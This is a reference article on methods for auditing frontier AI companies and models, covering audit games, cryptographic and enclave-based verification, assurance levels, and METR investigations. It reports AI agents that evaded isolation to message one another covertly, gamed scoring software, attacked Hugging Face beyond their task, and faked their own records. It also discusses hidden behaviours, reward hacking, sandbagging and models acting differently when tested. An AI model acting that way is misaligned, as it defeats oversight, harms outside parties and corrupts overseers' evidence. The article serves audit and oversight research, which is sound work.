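Human auditing games are slow, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

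With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by using a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. This is a black-box method, although an ordinary customer's interface may not allow it.

White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made little difference or lowered it on most of the others. On the group of models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

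The agent often made poor use of what the tools found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fit only the known test cases. A white-box tool detected internal activity related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to claim faults they didn't have. The agent then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. A more capable agent, or a skilled person, might learn more from the same access.

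For simpler models, queries alone can be enough. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. One kind of flaw reversed the effect of a risk factor, so that it improved the predicted outcome. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the weights of two models without planted flaws barely improved the accuracy of its descriptions. In Liu and Yang's earlier study of simulated networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models with a calculation tool also did as well without the weights as with them. The stroke models have only 25 inputs, so an auditor can vary them systematically. An auditor can't test every possible prompt to a language model, which was the concern Casper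 and colleagues raised.

Astra also reported many problems that were trivial or absent. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60 per cent of these failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small irregularities, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. An auditor that published the raw list would bury the serious faults or alarm people about harmless ones, but a program can check the claims with further queries before a person reviews them.

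These results qualify the claim that black-box access is insufficient. White-box access includes everything that black-box access offers, but an auditor with limited time can waste that time on internals that are hard to interpret. White-box access is most valuable when the outputs don't contain the information the auditor needs, as with substituted answers, or when the auditor needs to retrain the model. An auditor measuring a fairness gap would do better to ask for more queries. The developer and the auditor therefore need to agree on which claim the audit is testing before they can decide how much access is enough.

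### Planted faults and natural ones

Success rates from these experiments may not apply to accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow extra training like theirs alters a small and recognisable part of a model's internals. A fault that develops throughout a model's training may leave more diffuse traces and be harder to find.

Planted faults can also be unusually large, or of a kind the auditor expects. The only flaw Astra missed in the stroke models was the smallest reversed risk factor. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple program that Liu and Yang wrote with those three kinds in mind found all 24 flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well an AI auditor would find kinds of flaw nobody had anticipated.

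Laboratory tests can also underestimate what auditors can detect. In the sandbagging game, a team of experts designed the models to fool the auditors, as a malicious developer might. Sandbagging that arises by accident could be easier to catch, for example if the model writes out its reasons for underperforming.

### What a clean result can establish

A model that completes a dangerous task during an audit has the ability, but one that fails may either lack the ability or not have been given the right prompt, tools or training. Taylor and colleagues had no reliable way to confirm that a model had truly lost an ability, so under the rules of their game, no model whose performance had dropped by more than five percentage points could count as honest.

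An auditor that tests 300 requests drawn at random from real use and finds no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For a service that handles 10 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 100,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million requests without a failure. Even that would reveal little about how easily someone could find a rare harmful input by searching for it, because that person wouldn't choose requests at random.

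The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is becoming less safe to assume. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. If that trend has continued, models released since then recognise tests even more easily.

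Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act on it. But some evidence suggests that awareness changes behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being in a test reduced it. A model that recognises an audit may therefore look safer than it is. It could also look less safe than it is, since a model might behave badly in a simulation because nothing in it has real consequences.

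Test awareness in models gives auditors another reason to want white-box access. Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers changed how models behaved on safety tests by finding and altering internal signals of test awareness. An auditor could use such methods to estimate how much a model's good behavior depends on that awareness. A black-box auditor can only try to make its tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use, most of which developers hold.

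A company that faces repeated audits can also game the monitoring by shaping what it reports over time, as Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. Even an auditor with excellent detection tools needs to know that the records are genuine and that the model it tested is the one the public uses.

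## Checking claims without revealing the evidence

A developer can commit itself to a particular model by publishing the model's fingerprint, a short string of characters that a hash function computes from the model's file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can in practice build a second model with the same string or work out the weights from it. If the model customers receive has the same fingerprint as the one an auditor tested, it is the same model.

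It is hard to let outsiders confirm the fingerprint and the test result without giving them the weights, the data or the test questions, but several cryptographic and hardware methods make this possible. The top two levels of the assurance scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, AAL-3 and AAL-4, would need such tools. The methods differ in what outsiders still have to trust and in how large a model each can handle.

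### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the developer could prove that "the model with this fingerprint answered 91 of these 100 questions correctly" while keeping the model's weights secret.

Many such proofs build on the fact that two different straight lines cross at most once. If you compare two lines at a point chosen at random from a million, you will mistake one for the other at most one time in a million. The developer translates the model's computation into much more complicated curves, but two different curves of this kind also meet at only a small fraction of the possible points. A false result gives a different curve from the true one, so the auditor can catch it by comparing them at a few random points instead of repeating the computation. The developer commits to its numbers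 beforehand so that it can't adjust them to suit those points. It also masks the values it reveals.

An early demonstration came from Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. Their system covers training as well as testing:

1. The developer publishes fingerprints of its training examples.
2. It trains the model on them in an order set by public random numbers, and proves that it carried out each step correctly.
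3. It publishes the fingerprint of the finished weights.
4. An outsider sends a question in the form of a program, such as one that searches the training data for a photographer's pictures. The developer runs it privately and publishes the answer with a proof.

The outsider learns the answer and the model's architecture, which the system doesn't hide. Checking the answer requires trusting some standard assumptions in cryptography, but not the developer or an auditor. Without step 2, a developer could answer questions about a clean dataset that it never used. The system doesn't protect against tampering with the data itself.

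The models in these tests were small. Estimating where a film stood in a recommender system's ranking cost $0.42 for an answer within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. A copyright search through about 1,000 pictures cost $108. Measuring how recommendations would change if the developer had trained the system differently cost $8,456, because the developer has to prove the training twice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that this is 0.07 per cent of the average cost of a financial audit of a large American company, but frontier models are vastly larger, so auditing them would cost more.

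Proving how a large model was trained is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove. The paper's method avoids this by proving only how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass. The developer then proves the model's score on those questions.

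The table compares the figures from both papers with those in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which timed an existing proof system on Meta's Llama 2.

| Model size (parameters) | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | One training step on one image | up to 328 s | 0.01 s |
| 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s | 2.4 s |
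| 1.1–1.5 billion | Score on 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s |
| 13 billion | Score on 512 tokens | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

The last two rows are estimates that Liang and colleagues made by timing the main parts of the computation separately, on made-up numbers, and adding up the times. At that speed, a developer who proved the passages one after another would need about 36 hours for a test with 1,000 passages of this length on the largest model. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes such proofs as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

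*NanoZK* (2026) speeds this up by proving each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a check that takes only about 0.012 seconds, but it examines just one path through the network. Its proof also includes the weights on that path, so the developer gives up some secrecy in return for speed.

Where proofs are practical, a developer that must supply a valid one has almost no chance of getting away with substituted answers, which Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditor struggled to detect.

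### Secure enclaves

An enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip, can run much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs can handle. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how enclaves work. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also uses the secret number to sign a fingerprint of the enclave's software, a process called attestation. If the software is open source, anyone can build a copy and check that the fingerprints match. The developer and the auditor do this before they send in their secrets.

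Enclaves require more trust than zero-knowledge proofs do. If the chip's secret leaks, or if the manufacturer helps the computer's owner cheat, the guarantees fail. Some of the chip's built-in software is also closed, so users have to trust what the manufacturer says about it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several known types of attack, including side-channel attacks, which use indirect clues to what the chip is doing. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves where they are willing to trust the hardware.

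Enclaves can also give an auditor deep access to a model without a copy of its weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a test by the policy organisation Pour Demain in which evaluators could record and alter a model's internal activity inside an enclave, with a reported overhead of 33 to 38 per cent. Such access would let an auditor use some of the white-box methods from the laboratory experiments, but the developer and the auditor would still need to agree on which results could leave the enclave.

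### Hiding the test from the developer

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface shows the developer every question, and the questions can end up in training data even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions can't rule out a mistake. Some questions, such as those in a government's tests of hacking ability, are also sensitive in themselves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

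In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind pilot evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Google could not see the questions or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. AVERI tested the model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the pilot the first of its kind on a proprietary, "frontier class" model. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five biology questions.

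The pilot shows that the method can work on a commercial model. It is weaker evidence that the method would stop a determined developer from cheating. Normally a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to cheat the evaluator. Because Google was both the developer and the owner of the cloud service that hosted the enclave, the evaluators depended more heavily on the chip makers. A cloud service independent of both sides would be safer.

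Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, which makes it harder to agree on what the enclave will run. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes operations such as adding two tables of numbers, but nothing that can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions, even without knowing exactly what that code calculates.

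Under mutual privacy, a developer that fails can't tell whether its model is dangerous or a question was badly written. A second evaluator could review the questions in confidence. Even when the questions are hidden, a developer can submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions on a public ranking site and published the top scorer. If the scores of 27 equally good models differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. The auditor can prevent this selective reporting by publishing the result of every run.

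### One model, one hidden test

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model rarely helps people grow dangerous viruses. An auditor has 200 secret questions, and the model passes if it gives a dangerous answer to no more than two. The following procedure is based on the design by Schnabl and colleagues:

1. The developer publishes the model's fingerprint, which begins 7f3a. The auditor publishes the fingerprint of its questions and grading program, which begins c41e. Neither can now swap its material unnoticed.
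2. An independent cloud company starts an enclave with open-source testing software. Both sides check the chip's signed fingerprint of that software.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The software confirms that they match 7f3a and c41e.
4. The model answers the questions, and the grading program finds one dangerous answer. The enclave releases only the word "pass".
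5. The chip signs a certificate stating that model 7f3a passed test c41e, and the enclave posts it in a public log.
6. When the developer releases the model, it runs it for customers in other enclaves. These refuse to start unless the fingerprint is 7f3a. A customer's app checks the signature before sending any questions.

The public learns that the model passed and that the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested. Step 6 is the most demanding, because the developer has to serve customers from enclaves for as long as it makes the claim. Any update to the weights changes the fingerprint and requires a new test. If the developer also relies on filters or standing instructions to make the model safe, the fingerprint has to cover those too.

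Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The gap was mostly because their enclave ran on a general-purpose processor, and they expected a suitable graphics chip to cut the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues, who used such a chip, put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, citing a 2023 source. Size may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the largest models need several graphics chips and, as Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025, enclaves on graphics chips could not yet span more than one.

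Compression adds another complication because the prototype can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the tests, the compressed model answered 51 per cent of general knowledge questions correctly, while the full one answered 59 per cent correctly.

Even a technically flawless certificate covers only one computation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes such proofs as showing that a hidden model has a property like accuracy or fairness on a given set of test data. They can't show that the auditor chose the right test. If the 200 questions cover bacteria but not viruses, a genuine certificate still gives false reassurance. A model that recognises tests can also behave well in an enclave and badly elsewhere.

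The certificate also can't show that no other model exists. The developer might use a more dangerous model internally, or offer one to customers who don't check signatures. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for all the developer's computers, which is part of what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. A fingerprint can't show whether managers would delay a release after a failed test, as the company's safety framework may require.

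### Statistics from data that nobody can see

Some audits need information about people rather than about a model's weights. To find out whether a hiring system disadvantages women, an auditor has to know which applicants are women, but applicants may not want to share that with the employer or the auditor. Multiparty computation can help here by letting several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can read alone.

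Suppose three people apply for a job, and each applicant's secret is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. For each applicant, a program adds a random number to the secret to make the employer's share. An independent third party gets the negative of that random number.

| Applicant | Secret | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 51 | −50 |
| B | 0 | 17 | −17 |
| C | 1 | 83 | −82 |
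| Total | 2 | 151 | −149 |

Each side adds up its column and reveals only the total. Since 151 − 149 = 2, they learn that two applicants are women but not which two. If the employer hired A and B, adding only their shares gives 68 − 67 = 1, so one of the two women got a job. Real systems draw the random numbers from such a large range that no one can learn anything from a single share. They also need far more than three applicants, because the totals for a small group could reveal an individual's gender.

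*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol of this kind. Applicants decide whether to share their data after they learn the hiring result, and they give it to the third party, not the employer. Anyone who declines gets a dummy value, so the employer can't tell who took part. The job site InfoJobs tried the system on 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024, and the whole process took about 46 minutes.

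The trial shows that the method is fast enough for regular monitoring, but InfoJobs acted as the third party itself, so the trial didn't test the independence that privacy depends on. It also used only age and gender, which applicants may already give when they use the site. The protocol assumes that both sides follow the rules and don't pool their shares. The third party briefly handles each applicant's answer before splitting it, so applicants have to trust it to delete the original. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, found that job seekers trusted research centres more than commercial companies in this kind of role.

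Multiparty computation is much less practical for large models. If the protocol also has to withstand parties that cheat, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimate that training even an eight-layer network could require sending 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000. Multiparty computation is therefore best suited to simple statistics.

### Remote queries

Software from OpenMined lets an outside researcher get answers to specific questions about a company's AI system, and about how users interact with it, without seeing or copying the system. The researcher can write the analysis code using fake data in the same format as the real data. The company reviews the code and runs it on the real data, and the researcher receives only the result. OpenMined lists Twitter, Microsoft and Reddit among its partners, and NIST, the American standards agency, collaborates with it on AI evaluations.

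Remote queries suit open-ended research because the researcher can ask a new question after seeing the last answer. But the company can refuse a question, and if the code runs on its own computers, the researcher has to trust that it used the real data. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can address this trust problem if the company has committed to the data in advance.

Repeated questions can also reveal more than the company intended. Suppose a researcher asks how many of 1,000 users saw a violent video, and the answer is 312. If the answer for the same group without one particular user is 311, that user saw the video. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a little random noise to each answer, which makes results for small groups less reliable. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), OpenMined's software uses all of these techniques.

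### An AI model as the go-between

These methods need a precisely defined calculation, but many audit questions require judgement. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a company's internal messages show that it ignored a safety warning. A language model inside an enclave could read the messages and release only "yes" or "no". The company and the auditor would first agree on the model, its instructions and the documents, and then check the attestation. If the enclave releases one answer a week, the auditor receives at most 52 a year, however much the model reads.

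The two sides then have to trust the model's judgement as well as the chip. If they choose a model with public weights, both can examine it, but the company can also test wording on its own copy until it finds a version that produces a false "no". A model with secret weights is harder to test this way, but it could pass information to its maker through its answers, for instance by raising a false alarm as a signal. Requiring a majority of five models from different makers would make this harder.

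False flags are another problem. If a model wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless documents and checks 1,000 of them, an innocent company has less than one chance in 10,000 of having none flagged. The company therefore needs a way to appeal, perhaps by giving the model further documents that explain the one it flagged. But the auditor should record failed appeals, because otherwise a company could keep trying until one succeeded.

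The idea is still at the prototype stage. It is the only method here that could check whether a company follows its own policies, but a company that chooses which documents go into the enclave can leave out the damaging ones. To prevent this, a human auditor with broad access would have to connect the enclave directly to the company's records and return regularly to check that it was still connected and still being asked the right questions.

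## Audits of frontier AI companies so far

Outsiders who examine frontier AI companies still mainly read documents, question staff and test models, without using zero-knowledge proofs or enclaves. Their conclusions deserve more or less confidence depending on how long they had, what they saw and how much they took on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues organised these conditions into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

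### The four assurance levels

| Level | Duration | Access | Ready | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Already possible | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records and interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
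| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments starting soon after January 2026.

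An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, failures of basic safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor accepts most of what the company says, and so would miss a hidden model, an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a policy that staff ignore in practice. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

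At AAL-2, the auditor gathers most of the evidence itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. But the auditor still assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. If one of a company's ten systems lacks a safeguard, an auditor that picks three systems at random will miss the problem 70 per cent of the time. If the company picks the three, it can make sure the auditor misses the problem.

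An AAL-3 auditor can detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, by tracking how the company uses its computers. The auditor could still miss fraud that involves collusion or tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect sites without warning, take chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computers. They aim for the level of confidence that countries need before they rely on an arms control treaty. The audit could still fail if someone invented a new way to evade it.

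A higher assurance level means that the auditor's conclusion is more certain, not that the company is safer. For example, an AAL-3 auditor might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that some other professions would not count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit.

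### Abstraction errors and audit cards

An accurate audit can still mislead people. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as if it settled the risk of the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor clears the public chatbot but misses a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The paper calls this "portfolio blindness".
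- The company changes something around the model after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Safe parts combine into an unsafe whole. A model that refuses an openly harmful request may still help if software splits the job into many innocent-looking steps.
- The company protects its public product well and its secrets badly. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

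An auditor can avoid many of these errors by looking at a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. Computing records might reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, and interviews might reveal that staff routinely skip a required step.

Readers also need to know what the auditor did not examine. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for "audit cards", a standard format for reporting evaluations that includes the level and type of access. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, and the conditions that would invalidate the conclusions. But at the end of 2025, companies' own reports on new models often left out the outside evaluators' methods and sometimes didn't name the evaluators.

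Brundage and colleagues graded only one of the cases below. The other grades are this reference's own reading of their scale.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the report's argument. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

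On many points, METR still had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would fail if a developer tried to game the review. It also warned that the techniques behind Anthropic's argument looked insufficient for future models that can subvert tests and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them work at METR, so the grade isn't fully independent, but METR's reliance on the company's word fits the description of AAL-1.

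In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version, and a companion review covers a revised version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly in the revised version but could have added more analysis in places. METR also summarised what Anthropic planned to remove from the public text. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised a further review if any other change affected its opinions.

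Publishing both reviews lets readers match each opinion to the text it was about. Otherwise, if a company quietly corrects its report after an auditor criticises it, the criticism can look mistaken to anyone who reads the corrected text. On this reference's reading, these reviews are also AAL-1, because they assess the company's case for a single model and rely heavily on material the company chose to share.

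METR later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the risks that could arise if AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research by itself. METR also cites its own research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic relied on.

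A footnote in METR's review limits its claims to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the review doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Citing the review as evidence about Anthropic's models in general would be an example of portfolio blindness. Readers can easily miss a footnote, and an audit card would put the same information where they expect it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) takes a broader approach and looks at companies rather than individual models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the participants were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and METR concluded that models at all four had the means, motive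 and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations.

METR asked for each company's best internal model, which avoided the mistake of testing only public products. But a company could still have left out a model or described its monitoring too favourably. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants decided which non-public information METR could disclose, so the public version may omit findings the companies have seen. METR estimated risk rather than checking compliance with a standard, so this was more an evaluation than an audit. As evidence about the companies, it falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on this reference's reading.

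### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into programs by exploiting a specified flaw. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face instead. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. Goyal and colleagues call this investigation the only external one of the incident.

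Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about gaps in the data. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. That alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, which suggests that such investigations could become expensive when the records are very large.

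The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last one. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to fix the problem, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

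METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete, because the specified flaw could not be used to break into the program. They looked for a way to fool the scoring software, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined in to help the group.

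These findings are more specific than anything in the sabotage reviews, partly because the investigators worked from raw records. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full chains of thought. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

#### How complete the evidence was

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on the company to provide the right records. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could leave out agents that behaved differently. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some of the same ones, from a simpler search designed to find every agent that had used the main message board.

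METR then tested whether its transcripts were complete. The investigators chose 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Auditors can do the same elsewhere by checking one set of records against another that the company would have had to falsify separately.

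The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained a faked command, which misrepresented what an agent had done. The faked commands METR found were all obvious, small-scale experiments, but it could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. Auditors normally worry about deception by the company, but here the AI agents under investigation had been working on ways to falsify their own records.

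The investigators also could not run new experiments on the main model involved in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. The investigators could read what those agents had written but could not test, for example, whether the model would also attack when its task was possible. They therefore had weaker evidence about why the agents attacked than about what the agents did.

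People could not have read all of the records in the time available. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered the other 5 per cent or so of the attackers. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Auditors who depend on AI to read a company's records could reduce this risk by using models from a different developer, if the company allowed it.

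#### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It removed some background on how the main model was trained and used, along with some figures. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

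METR stated on the front page that, except where otherwise noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is much more informative than a blank space because readers learn whether the gaps matter without learning what was removed, although they still have to trust METR's judgement.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is direct evidence that depending on a company for future access can influence an auditor, even one that takes no fee. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since most auditors with the same incentive probably would not.

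On this reference's reading, the investigation rates AAL-1. The investigators had better evidence than that level requires of what the agents did during a few days in July, and they checked whether it was complete, which is more typical of higher levels. But they spent only six days at the company, examined one incident, and relied on OpenAI to say what records existed. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim yet. The METR report can't help much to settle it, because the investigators had agreed not to examine whether there was a wider pattern.

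### Embedded evaluators in practice

An embedded evaluator has time to learn how a company works and to notice what it doesn't disclose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with roughly the access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies also signed a White House agreement that month to work with outside assessors.

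More than 200 researchers and evaluators published a letter at about the same time on what such arrangements should include. Jefferson Public Radio reported that they wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and get the same access as a company's own safety staff. They also wanted companies to let in several evaluation groups, which makes it harder to rely on one friendly evaluator.

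#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The company wanted evaluators to see material too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and to report evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

Anthropic has given METR unusually favourable terms for an evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It gave up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.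 METR can describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

This is a clear improvement on the Hugging Face terms, under which OpenAI could remove almost anything non-public. But architecture could be relevant to some risks. If a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, for example, METR might be able to say that Anthropic had removed an important detail, but not explain why it was important. METR's right to comment on removals limits the damage, because readers would at least know that METR disagreed.

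Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the top tier so far. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also names Accenture as an evaluator and says it is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

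#### OpenAI

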